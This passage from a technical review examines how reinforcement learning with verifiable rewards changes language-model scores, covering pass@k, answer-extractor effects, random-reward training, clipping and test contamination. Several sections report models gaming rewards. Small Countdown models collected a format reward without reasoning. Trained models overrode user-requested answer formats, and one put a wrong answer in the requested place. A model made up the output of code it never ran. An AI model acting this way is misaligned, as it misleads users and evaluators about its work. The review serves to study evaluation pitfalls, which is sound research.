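On the questions with dependent searches, the starting model was slightly ahead with one attempt, at 36.3 per cent against the trained model's 33.5 per cent. The curves crossed at around four attempts, and the trained model led by 81 to 77 per cent at 64 attempts. This is the reverse of the mathematical results, where the trained model led at first and later lost its lead.

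Zhai and colleagues conclude that training enlarged the set of problems the model could solve, but the numbers are small. Six mathematics problems switched between solved and unsolved, with no net gain. If each change were a coin flip, a split at least as uneven as 5 to 1 would occur about 22 per cent of the time. Pooling the two types of search question gives 10 gains and 2 losses, and a split at least that uneven would occur by chance about 4 per cent of the time. That is reasonable evidence of some improvement, but it comes from a single trained model of this kind.

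It is weaker evidence for their claim that the starting model could not solve the new problems however many attempts it made. A model that fails all 64 attempts may still have a true success rate of up to about 4.6 per cent. Their analysis of the improvement also suggests that it did not come from new strategies. Both models gained little from more than two rounds of searching, and the trained model differed mainly in how it used the retrieved text. Zhai and colleagues describe training as reweighting strategies that the starting model already had.

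Their comparison with supervised fine-tuning shows that training does not inevitably narrow the range of searches a model tries. Fine-tuning on example searches for the same 200 questions reduced the number of solved dependent-search problems to 73. It also cut the average number of different query sequences per problem from 40 to 15, whereas the average after GRPO was 46.

### Reinforcement learning during pretraining

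Most pass@k studies start from models whose earlier training outsiders cannot control. In *RL Excursions during Pre-Training*, Bansal, Mohri and colleagues (2026) pretrained their own 1-billion-parameter model on 50 billion tokens of text and saved it at intervals. They then trained each saved version in two ways, either with GRPO alone or with supervised fine-tuning on one worked solution per problem, followed by GRPO on the same problems.

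Direct reinforcement learning worked after only 4 billion tokens of pretraining, raising pass@1 on GSM8K from about 2 to about 18 per cent and also raising pass@8 and pass@32. In the runs that began with fine-tuning, that stage greatly raised pass@32, and GRPO then raised pass@1 further but slightly lowered pass@32. Bansal and colleagues conclude that sharpening comes from the fine-tuning stage, not from reinforcement learning itself. They suggest that a model mainly refines solutions to the training problems if it has already seen them, and otherwise has to explore.

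Part of this contrast comes from the choice of starting model. With 10 billion or more tokens of pretraining, the two routes ended at about the same pass@32. Reinforcement learning seems to expand a model's abilities when compared with a raw pretrained model, but to sharpen existing ones when fine-tuning has already brought most of the gain. Whether RLVR adds anything at large k therefore depends on which model is used as the base.

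But fine-tuning cannot be the whole explanation, because the mathematics models in Yue and colleagues' study went from pretraining to reinforcement learning without it, and their base models still caught up. Bansal and colleagues also stopped at 32 attempts, and many of the crossings described earlier took more attempts than that. Training can therefore raise pass@32 even if the base model would catch up at 256 attempts.

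The prompts also complicate the comparison, because the pretrained models saw eight worked examples, while the trained models saw none and had been rewarded for using the expected format. Some runs from early checkpoints failed to improve, and the reported figures exclude them. Direct training was also less effective on the harder MATH problems, where adding 10 billion tokens of mathematics-heavy text to pretraining increased the gain from reinforcement learning more than quadrupling the model's size did.

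*Primitives and Paths* (Qu, 2026) proposes a way to reconcile these studies. If a base model already produces complete solutions fairly often, reinforcement learning mostly makes them more frequent, and pass@1 rises more than pass@k at large k. If it has the necessary skills but rarely combines them, successful training can raise both. If it lacks the skills, a right-or-wrong reward has little to reinforce. Qu's controlled tests on small models mostly fit this account, since pass@64 rose only where training could reach at least a few complete solutions.

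### What counts as a pass

These measures don't consider how a model reached its answer, with the partial exception of CoT-Pass@K. Guessing alone can produce a respectable score. AIME answers are whole numbers from 0 to 999, so a model that picked one at random would have a 23 per cent chance of being right at least once in 256 attempts and a 64 per cent chance in 1,024. A model that could rule out implausible numbers would do better.

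Yue and colleagues tried to reduce this problem by asking a base model for AIME answers without any reasoning and removing the questions it occasionally got right. The curves kept a similar shape on the remaining 18 questions. This filter removes questions that are easy to guess, but it would miss a shortcut that works only after the model has written a page of plausible text. Programming tests are safer because a random program almost never passes all of them, though a memorised one would.

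Contamination is harder to exclude, because a recalled solution may be correct at every step and would then pass checks of both the answer and the reasoning. Wen and colleagues acknowledge that they cannot tell whether the base model solved the MATH500 and AMC23 problems or recalled their solutions.

Shortcuts can also make pass@k misleading. Suppose a base model never solves a certain problem by careful reasoning but uses a shortcut that gives the right answer in 2 per cent of attempts. Its chance of passing within 256 attempts is 99.4 per cent. If training removes the shortcut, the trained model no longer solves the problem, and this counts as lost ability. Some of the problems that trained models lose could be of this kind, although most of the rare successes checked by hand appeared to come from valid solutions.

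An unchanged score is just as ambiguous. In the next invented example, the shortcut happens to give the right answer, and the table shows the number of correct attempts by method.

| Model | Correct by shortcut | Correct by careful method | Pass@1 | Pass@256 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Base | 2% | 10% | 12% | Nearly 100% |
| Trained, shortcut removed | 0% | 60% | 60% | Nearly 100% |
| Trained, shortcut amplified | 60% | 0% | 60% | Nearly 100% |

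Both trained models fit the description of sharpening, since training made an existing behaviour more frequent in each. But they would behave very differently on a version of the problem where the shortcut fails.

Kim and colleagues found that a base model and a trained model with nearly equal pass@256 produced correct answers that were not equally useful for fine-tuning. Fine-tuning the 1.5-billion-parameter base model on its own correct answers raised its test accuracy only from 62.6 to 63.4 per cent. Fine-tuning it on the trained model's correct answers raised accuracy to 74.2 per cent, close to the trained model's 74.8 in that experiment. If reinforcement learning only filtered out wrong answers, the two sets of correct answers should have been similarly useful.

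The experiment supports the conclusion that good answers were much rarer before training, but not their inference that the base model's output contained none. It also doesn't show why the trained model's answers were better. Those answers were not longer than the base model's and contained fewer phrases such as "let's verify", so neither length nor visible self-checking explains the improvement.

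Qu suggests testing a model on the individual steps of a problem as well as the whole problem. A model that often gets the final answer but cannot carry out the steps needed to reach it may be recalling the answer or using a shortcut. The test can also give false positives. Some of Qu's models used an operation correctly inside full solutions but failed almost every time when tested on it alone.

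## How much of the measured gain is answer format

Pass@k, like ordinary accuracy, depends on the answer extractor, so part of a measured gain can come from the model changing where it writes its answers.

### How one answer can get two scores

Mathematics models often put the final answer inside a typesetting command that draws a box around it. Some answer extractors look only for the last such box, while others look for a line such as "Answer: B", a number after four hash signs, or the last number in the text. A correct answer anywhere else counts as wrong.

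A score is therefore the product of how often the extractor finds an answer and how often the answers it finds are right. Suppose a base model solves a problem in 60 per cent of attempts but boxes only 30 per cent of its answers, with right and wrong answers equally likely to be boxed. If the extractor reads only boxed answers, the model scores 18 per cent. If training raises the boxing rate to 90 per cent and changes nothing else, the score rises to 54 per cent.

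This change would look like sharpening in a pass@k comparison. The base model has a 99.8 per cent chance of boxing at least one correct answer in 32 attempts, so the trained model's large lead at one attempt almost disappears.

### Scoring the same outputs twice

Lyu (2026), in *Same Answer, New Box*, measured how much of the gain in released models comes from answer format. Lyu generated answers from a base model and its RLVR-trained version, then scored the same stored text with two extractors, so any difference between the two scores comes from the extractor.

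The study covered seven pairs of models, each consisting of a pretrained model and the same model after RLVR, with no fine-tuning on example answers in between. The base models were Qwen2.5-Math-7B, Qwen2.5-7B, Qwen2.5-1.5B, Mistral-7B and DeepSeek-Math-7B. Six of the trained models came from the SimpleRL project and one from Open-Reasoner-Zero.

The main tests were multiple-choice questions outside mathematics, the subject rewarded in training. MMLU and MMLU-Pro cover many academic subjects, and ARC-Challenge covers school science. Every model answered 500 questions from each benchmark under each of two prompts, one that asked for the final letter in a box and one that did not specify a format.

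Lyu copied nine extractors from six public code repositories, including four that can score multiple-choice answers, and calls them harness extractors. The second scoring used a fixed extractor written for the study. It accepts a letter in a box, after a phrase such as "the answer is", alone on a line, or after the word "option". If it finds none of these, the response counts as wrong. The calculation is then:

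reported gain = trained model's score − base model's score, using a harness extractor

remaining gain = trained model's score − base model's score, using the fixed extractor

format gain = reported gain − remaining gain

format share = format gain ÷ reported gain

One ARC-Challenge question asks for a runner's average speed. Qwen2.5-7B ended its response with "The correct answer is B) 5 m/s.", while its trained version put the letter B in a box. Both answers are correct, but a box-only extractor gives credit only to the second. Over all 500 questions, with the prompt that asked for a box, that extractor measured a gain of 30.6 points. The fixed extractor measured a gain of 9.8 points on the same responses, so the format gain was 20.8 points and the format share was 68 per cent. The other harness extractors gave very different results.

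| Extractor | Where it looks | Gain (points) |
|---|---|---|
| MATH evaluation code | Last box | +30.6 |
| Open-Reasoner-Zero | Last box | +30.6 |
| Fixed extractor | Box, or an answer stated in the text | +9.8 |
| Qwen2.5-Math | Box, then letters in the text | +1.0 |
| simple-evals | A line "Answer: X" | −1.8 |

Even 9.8 is probably too high. The fixed extractor found no answer in 56 of the base model's 500 responses, compared with 7 of the trained model's. In 43 of those 56, the Qwen2.5-Math extractor found the correct letter, usually because the model had written out the whole option on its own line. Independent readers checked 80 of the questions and found both models 90 per cent accurate.

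### The pooled result

Lyu combined the results by adding up the gains before dividing, so that a comparison with almost no reported gain could not dominate the average. A comparison counted only if the harness extractor reported a clear gain and the fixed extractor found answers in at least half of each model's responses, at similar rates. These rules left 46 comparisons from four of the seven pairs. The other three pairs were excluded because DeepSeek-Math-7B showed no clear gain and the 1.5-billion-parameter base model, which two pairs share, nearly always wrote until it reached the length limit.

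The average gain was 22.5 points with the harness extractors and 4.0 points with the fixed extractor, so answer format accounted for 82 per cent of the measured gain. The 95 per cent interval, 77 to 87 per cent, reflects uncertainty from the choice of questions but not the choice of models.

Requiring a clear reported gain tends to select comparisons in which the harness extractor missed many of the base model's answers. When the pool included every comparison with a nonzero reported gain, the share of the gain due to answer format fell to 75 per cent. The selection rule affected the result more than any other choice Lyu tested in the main analysis.

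The trained models scored higher largely because they boxed more answers. Among responses in which the fixed extractor could find an answer, 27 per cent of the base models' and 58 per cent of the trained models' contained a box. Asking for a box narrowed this difference but did not remove it. Answer format accounted for 79 per cent of the measured gain when the prompt asked for a box and 86 per cent when it did not.

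To check the fixed extractor, Lyu had two language models read 2,720 of the responses and a third settle their disagreements. None of the three was given the correct answers or told which model had written each response. Based on their readings, the format share was 77 per cent. They agreed with the fixed extractor on 98.6 per cent of the responses where it had found an answer. In about a tenth of all responses, they found an answer that it had missed, and these answers were correct more often for the trained models. The sample was too small to show whether the difference between 77 and 82 per cent is real, and no person has read the responses.

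The result depends much more on the harness extractor. Answer format accounted for 85 and 83 per cent of the gain with the two box-only extractors, but 56 per cent with the Qwen2.5-Math extractor, which also accepts letters in the text. Nearly all of the pooled reported gain came from extractors that look for a box first, so the 82 per cent estimate applies to that kind of extractor, used on 7-billion-parameter models from one project.

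### Where the gain is mostly in the answers

In free-form mathematics, where the answer is a number or an expression, the format gain was close to zero. On GSM8K and MATH-500, both the base and trained models boxed 96 to 97 per cent of the answers that the fixed extractor could find. The gains over eight comparisons summed to 77.8 points with a box-only extractor and 76.8 with the fixed extractor. They summed to only 61.0 points with the Qwen2.5-Math extractor, so an extractor can also understate a gain. Boxing probably accounts for little of the crossing pass@k curves for Qwen models on mathematics.

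The format share also fell sharply in a larger pair, Qwen2.5-32B and its version trained with DAPO, a variant of GRPO. Wen and colleagues had used the same pair to compare sound reasoning. Over nine comparisons, format accounted for 2.0 of the 94.0 points of reported gain, or 2 per cent, with an interval from −19 to 20 per cent. Lyu had declared in advance that a share below 40 per cent would limit the main finding to models of 7 billion parameters or fewer.

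The 32B base model boxed its answers in 99 per cent of responses when the prompt asked it to. Seven of the nine comparisons used the other prompt, under which the base model almost never boxed its answers and the trained model did so in only 15 per cent of responses. The MATH extractor counted those few boxed answers and measured gains of about 10 to 12 points. The fixed extractor, which could find most of both models' answers, measured gains of about the same size, but this agreement was partly a coincidence. The improvement in answers looks real, but one pair of models cannot show whether the difference from the smaller models comes from size, training method or base model.

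The format gain can also be large in free-form mathematics if training rewards an unfamiliar format. In *Learned Reporting Preferences in RLVR Can Conflict with the Current Request*, Chang, Zhang and Wu (2026) trained instruction-tuned models on GSM8K and rewarded correct answers written after four hash signs, the marker used in the dataset's solutions. They scored the results with a strict reader, which accepts only a number after the hash signs, and a lenient one, which takes the last number in the response if there is no number after the hash signs.

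| Model | Strict score before | Strict score after | Lenient gain (points) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5 1.5B | 11.1% | 75.4% | +4.6 |
| SmolLM2 1.7B | 10.2% | 41.5% | +5.2 |
| Qwen2.5 7B | 77.7% | 91.6% | −0.2 |
| OLMo-2 7B | 65.6% | 85.4% | +4.1 |

Rewording the prompt raised the smallest Qwen model's strict score from 11.1 to 54.4 per cent without any training. Annotators who did not know which model had written each response judged a sample and estimated that this model's answers had improved by 2 to 5 points, while its strict score rose by 64. Because of sampling error, the true improvement could be anywhere between −27 and +30 points, so the answers may not have improved at all, and the strict score greatly overstated any improvement.

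The reward's format requirement produced most of the strict gain. When Chang and colleagues rewarded correct answers in any format, the small Qwen model's average gain fell from 62.7 to 7.3 points. When they used boxes in both the prompt and the reward, its gain was 6.9 points, because it already boxed answers when asked. SmolLM2 gained about 30 points with either marker, since it rarely produced either one in readable form before training. Across these experiments, the format gain was large only when the model seldom used the rewarded format before training.

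### The base model's score is the unstable one

Answer format usually inflates a measured gain because the scorer misses correct answers from the base model, not because it gives the trained model too much credit. The SimpleRL-Zoo paper reported MMLU scores for Qwen2.5-Math-7B before and after training. Lyu's outputs from the same two models, under the prompt that asked for a boxed answer, allow a rough comparison.

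| Source of the score | Base model | Trained model |
|---|---|---|
| Published by SimpleRL-Zoo | 38.0% | 56.6% |
| New outputs, box-only extractor | 24.0% | 55.8% |
| New outputs, fixed extractor | 53.6% | 57.4% |

The trained model's scores are within two points of each other, while the base model's differ by almost 30 points. Lyu did not reproduce any published evaluation. The evaluation that reported the 18.6-point gain used different questions, prompts and sampling settings, and its script also accepted letters in the text, so we can't tell from these figures how much of that gain came from answer format.

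Other papers may have the same problem. In an essay Lyu cites, Nikhil Chandak and colleagues compared the base-model scores in seven reinforcement learning papers with official figures. Most of the papers' scores were lower, which they attribute partly to answer format and faulty extraction.

### Learning the format before the task

A model can also learn the answer format before it learns the task. Park, Kaur and Arora (2025), in *How Does RL Post-training Induce Skill Composition?*, trained Qwen2.5 models on Countdown, a puzzle where the player combines given numbers with arithmetic to reach a target. A properly formatted answer earned a reward of 0.1, and a correct expression earned another 0.9.

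The models with 1.5 and 3 billion parameters often learned to collect the 0.1 first. They began attempting the puzzle without writing out their reasoning, which made their responses much shorter. In some runs, they later resumed reasoning and solved most puzzles, but in others they never did. The 7-billion-parameter model did not take this shortcut.

Park and colleagues suggest that the larger model already solved enough puzzles for correct answers to be worth more than the format reward. If a long attempt earns nothing unless it is correct, it must succeed more than 10 per cent of the time to beat a guaranteed format reward of 0.1. The 7-billion-parameter model initially solved 10 per cent of three-number puzzles but only 2 per cent of four-number ones, which made up most of the training set. The explanation could still hold if long attempts usually earned the format reward even when wrong.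 If 90 per cent of them did, the break-even success rate would be only about 1 per cent.

Small groups of rollouts made it harder for a model to stop using the shortcut, because few of those groups contained a correct answer to learn from. Park and colleagues therefore began with groups of 16 for the smallest model and 8 for the next smallest, then reduced them to 4 once the model had stopped using the shortcut. They left unstable runs out of their main results, so those results are a poor guide to how often the shortcut persists.

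The smallest model did not escape in any of three runs when trained only on the easier three-number puzzles, even with groups of 16, but it escaped in all three runs when trained only on four-number puzzles. It also escaped more often when the training set included a wider variety of solution patterns.

### When the user asks for a different format

A model that learns one format may stop following requests for another. Chang and colleagues trained two versions of the instruction-tuned Qwen2.5-7B, rewarding one for boxed answers and the other for answers after hash signs. They then tested each version on requests for each format and repeated the experiment with five random seeds.

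When the prompt asked for an answer after hash signs, 95.5 per cent of the model's responses gave one before training. After training with boxed answers, the rate fell to about 60, 26, 60 and 21 per cent in four runs and rose to 98 per cent in the other. Nearly all the responses that omitted the requested format contained a box instead. The rate also fell in the same four runs with two other wordings of the request.

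The reverse training did no comparable harm. Models rewarded for marking answers with hash signs still boxed them in at least 99.5 per cent of responses when asked. Boxing may already have been the stronger habit, which would explain why only rewarding boxed answers led models to override requests for the other format.

A test that asks for the rewarded format would miss this change, and so would a lenient answer parser. With lenient parsing, the GSM8K results showed little sign that the mismatch between the rewarded and requested formats affected the answers themselves. But a program that expected the answer after hash signs would have failed on most responses from two of the trained models.

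To check whether a format preference can be learned separately, Chang and colleagues fine-tuned a model on two versions of 7,377 worked answers that differed only in the final marker. The starting model scored 56 points lower when asked for hash signs than when asked for a box. Fine-tuning on the hash-sign version reversed this to a 54-point advantage for hash signs, while the boxed version left the preference almost unchanged. Both fine-tuned models also solved fewer problems, with lenient accuracy falling from 70 to about 55 per cent, so a model can learn a format while getting worse at the task.

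A model can use the requested format and still put the wrong answer there. On MATH-500, one model trained to put its answer after hash signs gave the correct value in a box but a wrong value after the hash signs in 67 of 500 responses. In one of them, it derived −50 and then reported 50.

This interference does not always occur. When the same researchers tested OLMo-2 with JSON and XML, two structured text formats, it followed more than 97 per cent of the requests before training. After training, its compliance differed by less than a percentage point depending on which of the two formats it was trained with.

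### A shortcut or a useful skill?

Putting an answer where the prompt asks for it is a useful skill, because software that uses the answer has to find it. A higher strict score can therefore measure a real improvement in following the requested format.

The formatting habit becomes a shortcut when the model uses the format regardless of the request. In the four runs that got worse, boxed training made the model's format depend less on the user's request. The habit worked when the request matched the training and failed when the request changed. Countdown is a clearer example of a shortcut, because the formatted answer earned a reward without the reasoning needed to solve the puzzle. In later experiments with uninformative rewards, rewarding a box alone could raise MATH scores, which may reflect either kind of change.

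Training can change whether a model gives an answer as well as where it puts it. In a pilot with a different prompt, Lyu found a format share of only 31 per cent for Qwen2.5-Math-7B on MMLU. The base model gave no readable answer in 45 per cent of its responses, compared with 24 per cent for the trained model. When they did answer, their accuracy was almost the same, at 55.8 per cent for the base model and 56.7 per cent for the trained one. Training had mostly taught the model to commit to an answer, which is useful to someone asking a question but is weak evidence of better knowledge or reasoning.

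### What an evaluator can do

Lyu recommends naming the extractor behind each score and reporting how often it finds an answer in the base model's responses. An evaluator can measure that rate before any reinforcement learning. For Mistral-7B, the MATH extractor found an answer in only about 4 per cent of the out-of-domain multiple-choice responses, far too few for a useful baseline. If the full responses are saved, anyone can rescore them with a second extractor on an ordinary computer.

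The second extractor needs checking too. In a pilot with Llama-3.1-8B, training changed where the model put its answers, so the fixed extractor missed more of them and measured accuracy fell 19 points on 100 questions. Among the answers it found, 75.5 per cent of the trained model's were correct, compared with 73.8 per cent of the base model's. A large difference between the models in how often the extractor finds an answer is a reason to have people read a sample of outputs from both.

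For multiple-choice tests, an evaluator can avoid extracting answers from generated text by comparing the probabilities the model gives to the options. One widely used evaluation package does this by default for MMLU. Testing written reasoning still requires generated answers, but comparing probabilities is a useful second measurement. In a survey of 18 model releases, Lyu found that 13 of 17 sets of out-of-domain multiple-choice results came from generated text.

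Re-scoring old responses cannot show whether a model still follows a new request. Tu and colleagues recommend either rewarding models during training for following instructions or formats, or testing this ability separately. The experiment by Chang and colleagues offers a simple test, which is to ask the base and trained models for a format that training did not reward and count how often each uses it before checking whether the answers are right.

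## Training with random or wrong rewards

Re-scoring can show that a trained model's answers improved, but not that the reward caused the improvement. To test that, researchers can train the same model again on the same problems, with the same algorithm and number of steps, but give it a spurious reward that carries either no information or wrong information about correctness. If the score still rises, the reward did not teach the model which answers were right, so the gain must come from the pretrained model, a side effect of the algorithm, or the way the test measures accuracy.

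### One model, five rewards

The best-known test of this kind is *Spurious Rewards* (Shao, Li and colleagues, 2025). It used GRPO to train Qwen2.5-Math-7B, a pretrained mathematics model, on DeepScaleR, a collection of competition problems. Before training, the model solved 49.4 per cent of MATH-500. The table shows how much this score rose with each reward after 300 steps.

| Reward | What earned a reward of 1 | Gain on MATH-500 (points) |
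|---|---|---|
| True | The correct answer | +29.1 |
| Majority vote | The starting model's most common answer in 64 attempts | +27.1 |
| Incorrect | A wrong answer that had won such a vote | +24.1 |
| Random | Any answer, with probability one half | +21.4 |
| Format | Any answer that contained a non-empty box | +13.8 |

The random reward is the cleanest control because it doesn't depend on the rollout's answer. Rewarding the majority answer gives the model real information, since that answer is often correct. Even the incorrect reward may give it some. For that reward, Shao and colleagues kept only the training problems where the majority answer was wrong, then rewarded rollouts that gave the same wrong answer. They suggest that many of these answers are close to the right ones, so the reasoning behind them may be mostly sound. A rollout also has to state a readable answer to match any label,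 so the incorrect reward partly works like the format reward. The format reward's effect may in turn overlap with the format gain that re-scoring measures.

GRPO subtracts the group's average reward, so when rewards are random, a correct rollout that gets no reward has a negative advantage. Over many groups, the upward and downward pushes on correct rollouts cancel, and so do those on wrong ones. The fact that most rewarded answers happen to be correct therefore doesn't by itself explain why random rewards work.

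The probability of a reward affected how quickly the score rose more than how much it rose. With probabilities of 0.7, 0.3 and even 0.001, the score eventually rose by 15 to 20 points. At 0.001, fewer than 2 per cent of groups of 16 would contain any reward. A probability of zero changed nothing, because every advantage was zero.

The gap between true and random rewards was wider on newer problems. On AIME 2024, random rewards added 10.2 points and true rewards added 15.3. On AIME 2025, true rewards had a clear advantage, and the other rewards changed the score by between −0.4 and +4.5 points. Each test has only 30 problems, so small differences mean little.

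Shao and colleagues repeated the experiment on eight other models. The two general-purpose Qwen2.5 models improved clearly with every reward except the random one, which helped smaller models less. The OLMo 2 models, from the Allen Institute for AI, improved significantly only with true rewards. Meta's Llama 3 models stayed about level or got worse with spurious rewards. Two published methods that need few or no correct answers also worked on Qwen models but, with few exceptions, did little for the others. One trains on unlabelled test questions, using majority answers as labels, and the other trains on a single example.

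### Code that the model never runs

Some of the gain came from the model's existing tendency to write code. Qwen2.5-Math-7B wrote Python in 65 per cent of its MATH-500 answers, although it could not run it. When asked for the distance between (2, −6) and (−4, 3), it wrote a short program and made up the output, 10.816653826391969, which is accurate to 15 digits. It then gave the exact answer, 3√13. Training with random rewards raised the share of answers containing code to 95.6 per cent. Most of the other rewards raised it to about 90 per cent within 15 training steps.

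Before training, Qwen2.5-Math-7B was right in 60.9 per cent of the answers that contained code and 28.0 per cent of the rest. The model may have written code mainly for problems it found easy, so Shao and colleagues tested whether code itself helps by forcing every answer to begin "Let's solve this using Python." The score rose from 49.4 to 64.4 per cent without any training. With the same opening, the score of Llama3.1-8B-Instruct, an instruction-tuned model, fell from 36.8 to 15.2 per cent. When the researchers rewarded Qwen2.5-Math-7B only for including the word "python", more than 99 per cent of its answers contained code within 20 training steps, and its score rose at least as much as it had with the forced opening.

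They also tried to stop the model from writing code by withholding the reward from any answer that contained it. Under this rule, the format reward no longer helped Qwen2.5-Math-7B, but the incorrect reward still produced its full gain on MATH-500 and smaller gains on harder tests. Writing more code was therefore only one of the ways training raised scores. Training may also have raised them by making the model repeat itself less.

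After 150 steps, the model trained with random rewards wrote code in 410 of 500 answers and scored 65.0 per cent, while the one trained with true rewards wrote code in 237 and scored 78.2 per cent. True rewards also made code more common at first, but the share then fell as the model became better at solving problems in words. Random rewards produced 21.4 points of improvement and true rewards 29.1, but this doesn't mean that about three quarters of the usual improvement is a placebo effect. That would be right only if true rewards produced the same change as random ones and then added to it.

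Qwen2.5-7B, the general-purpose model, wrote code in 92.2 per cent of its answers and got 39.9 per cent of those right, compared with 61.5 per cent of its answers without code. Training with true, majority-vote or incorrect rewards made it write less code. In those runs, questions that switched from code to words accounted for 93.9 per cent of the improvement. A version of OLMo 2 fine-tuned on example answers was also less accurate with code, which it wrote in 98 per cent of its answers. Only true and majority-vote rewards made it write less code. An informative reward can therefore reverse a dominant habit, as long as the model still produces the alternative often enough for it to be rewarded.

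### How clipping could favour existing habits

If random advantages cancel on average, some other part of the update must push the model in a consistent direction. Shao and colleagues propose that this is clipping, which in GRPO limits how far one batch of rollouts can move the model.

GRPO usually makes several small updates on each batch. Each update computes a ratio r for every token in the rollouts, which is the token's current probability divided by its probability when the model generated it. If the probability has risen from 50 to 60 per cent, r is 1.2. With the common clipping limit of 0.2, the update stops pushing a token's probability up once r passes 1.2, and stops pushing it down once r falls below 0.8. Clipping never blocks a push back towards the starting probability.

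If a random reward gives half of the rollouts an advantage of +1 and the other half −1, the average update to a token's probability depends on how far that probability has already moved.

| Ratio r | Push if the advantage is +1 | Push if the advantage is −1 | Average push |
|---|---|---|---|
| Below 0.8 | +1 | 0 (clipped) | +0.5 |
| 0.8 to 1.2 | +1 | −1 | 0 |
| Above 1.2 | 0 (clipped) | −1 | −0.5 |

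Clipping therefore tends to return tokens to their starting probabilities, but it works unevenly on tokens that are already very likely. *Reasoning or Memorization?* (Wu, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) gives the example of a token that starts with a probability of 0.85. Clipping would push it down only if its probability rose above 1.02, which is impossible, but can push it up if its probability falls below 0.68. The average push on any token that starts above about 0.83 is therefore upward or zero, and the model becomes more certain of choices it already made most of the time. A token that starts at 0.5 can leave its range of 0.4 to 0.6 in either direction, so clipping gives it no consistent push.

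This could explain why a habit made of near-certain tokens becomes stronger. It is less clear why this would make the model start writing code more often, since Qwen2.5-Math-7B did so in only 65 per cent of its answers before training. The explanation is more plausible if the model is nearly certain to write code on some problems and the effect spreads to other problems through the shared weights.

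Shao and colleagues tested clipping by switching it off in three ways. In one, they removed the limit from the calculation. In the other two, they changed the batch sizes so that the model made only one update per batch, which keeps r at exactly 1. None of these runs reproduced the increase in code or the rise in accuracy over 650 steps. But results varied widely when they repeated unclipped training with other random seeds, and some runs improved by chance. Shao and colleagues presented the clipping explanation as a hypothesis in the first version of their paper, in June 2025, and as a finding in the abstract of the February 2026 revision.

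### Recall of leaked test problems

Wu and colleagues accept that clipping strengthens what the model already does, but argue that in this case it strengthens the recall of leaked answers. When they repeated the main experiment, random and incorrect rewards raised the MATH-500 score of Qwen2.5-Math-7B but had little effect on Llama3.1-8B-Instruct or harmed it.

Researchers tested pretrained models for contamination by giving them the first 60 per cent of each test problem and asking them to continue. The table shows how often each model reproduced the rest word for word.

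| Test | Problems | Qwen2.5-Math-7B | Llama3.1-8B |
|---|---|---|---|
| MATH-500 | 500 | 54.6% | 3.8% |
| AMC | 83 | 42.2% | 0% |
| AIME 2024 | 30 | 20.0% | 0% |
| AIME 2025 | 30 | 0% | 0% |
| Minerva | 272 | 0.4% | 0% |
| LiveMathBench (May 2025) | 100 | 0% | 0% |

Qwen2.5-Math-7B had clearly been trained on many of the older problems. It also answered 53.6 per cent of the truncated MATH-500 problems correctly, against 2.4 per cent for Llama. Given a prompt that stopped after "For how many positive integers n > 1 is", the general-purpose Qwen2.5-7B supplied the rest of the question, which asks when 2²⁴ is a perfect nth power, and gave the correct answer, 7. Minerva shows almost no sign of leakage, so recall is unlikely to explain the base model's lead on that benchmark at large k in the experiments of Yue and colleagues.

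A model that can recite a problem doesn't necessarily recall its answer whenever it sees the full text. Shao and colleagues report that Qwen2.5-Math-7B stayed accurate when they changed the numbers in familiar problems, which a model could not do by recall alone. In their examples, however, it stopped writing code when they retold the same problem as a different story. Familiar wording may therefore cue a useful method as well as a memorised answer. *Spurious Rewards Paradox* (2026), a study of the network's layers, supports the recall explanation.

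Wu and colleagues also found that the base model's starting score was too low because Qwen's official chat template considerably reduced its accuracy. The template wraps each question in markers that a purely pretrained model has not learned to use. Much of the apparent gain from reinforcement learning only brought the model back to the score it reached without the template when it always chose its most likely next token. Chandak, Goel and Prabhu argue that if reinforcement learning improves reasoning, the trained model should at least beat the base model prompted with a few worked examples, which requires no training. *Spurious Rewards and Spurious Prompts*, a post from the team that ran the random-reward experiments, shows that a prompt unrelated to the task improved Qwen2.5-Math-7B's MATH-500 score by 19.4 per cent over the default prompt, apparently meaning percentage points. If so, the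 prompt raised the score nearly as much as 300 steps of training with random rewards did.

To test without contamination, Wu and colleagues wrote a program that generates arithmetic expressions from random numbers and operations. They trained Qwen2.5-Math-7B separately on 700 five-step and 700 ten-step expressions, and held back 300 of each for testing. Correct rewards steadily raised performance until the model did better than the starting model's best of 16 attempts. Random rewards made training unstable and gave at most a small gain on the five-step problems, which faded on the ten-step ones. Rewarding wrong answers and penalising right ones made performance collapse quickly.

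Wu and colleagues conclude that contamination, not Qwen's mathematical strength, explains the gains on MATH-500. Their experiment does not fully support this, because it changed more than contamination. The problems were long calculations with decimal answers, and the model's answers were much less certain before training. By Wu and colleagues' own account of clipping, that uncertainty alone would be enough to stop random rewards from helping. The correct reward also gave partial credit for close answers, while the random one was either 0 or 1, so the two differed in detail as well as accuracy. The result shows that random rewards do not improve Qwen2.5-Math-7B on every kind of mathematics. A cleaner comparison would use new problems similar to MATH-500 in style and difficulty.

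The model's answers to MATH-500 overlapped more with its earlier answers after training with random rewards than after training with correct rewards (0.601 against 0.555, where 1 means identical text). On ten-step arithmetic, the figures were 0.251 and 0.193. The higher overlap on MATH-500 is consistent with recall, but also with a model that kept writing the same kind of program.

### Model strength instead of clipping

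Chen, Li and colleagues (2025), in *Exploration vs Exploitation*, dispute both explanations. They trained Qwen2.5-Math-7B with random rewards several times, with and without clipping, and saw roughly the opposite of what Shao and colleagues had reported. Accuracy often rose without clipping, and clipping could lower it. The clipping limit also took effect for at most 0.2 per cent of tokens in these runs.

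They support this by calculating that, for their training settings, the ordinary part of the update is at least 17 times as large as the correction that clipping makes, and they conclude that clipping provides no useful signal. But under random rewards the ordinary part averages zero, so its total grows roughly with the square root of the number of steps, while a consistent bias grows in proportion to the number of steps. A perfectly consistent bias 17 times smaller would therefore catch up after about 300 (17²) steps, which is the length of Shao and colleagues' main runs. The bound also covers only the upper limit on r, but in Wu and colleagues' example the lower limit produces the push on a near-certain token. The repeated runs are therefore better evidence against the clipping explanation than the calculation is.

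Chen and colleagues did find that clipping consistently affected entropy, a measure of how evenly a model spreads probability over its options. During random-reward training, entropy fell steadily with clipping and rose without it. The two sides therefore agree that clipping concentrates a model on what it already tends to write, but they disagree about whether this makes Qwen2.5-Math-7B more accurate.

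Chen and colleagues argue that the outcome depends on how strong the model is on the training problems. If n of the G rollouts in a group are correct and GRPO does not divide by the standard deviation, a true reward gives the correct rollouts a combined advantage of n(G − n)/G, while a random reward gives them zero on average. With groups of 16, the difference is 4 when half of the rollouts are correct and 1.75 when 14 are. A model that is usually right therefore loses less advantage under a random reward, and its accuracy should vary less during training.

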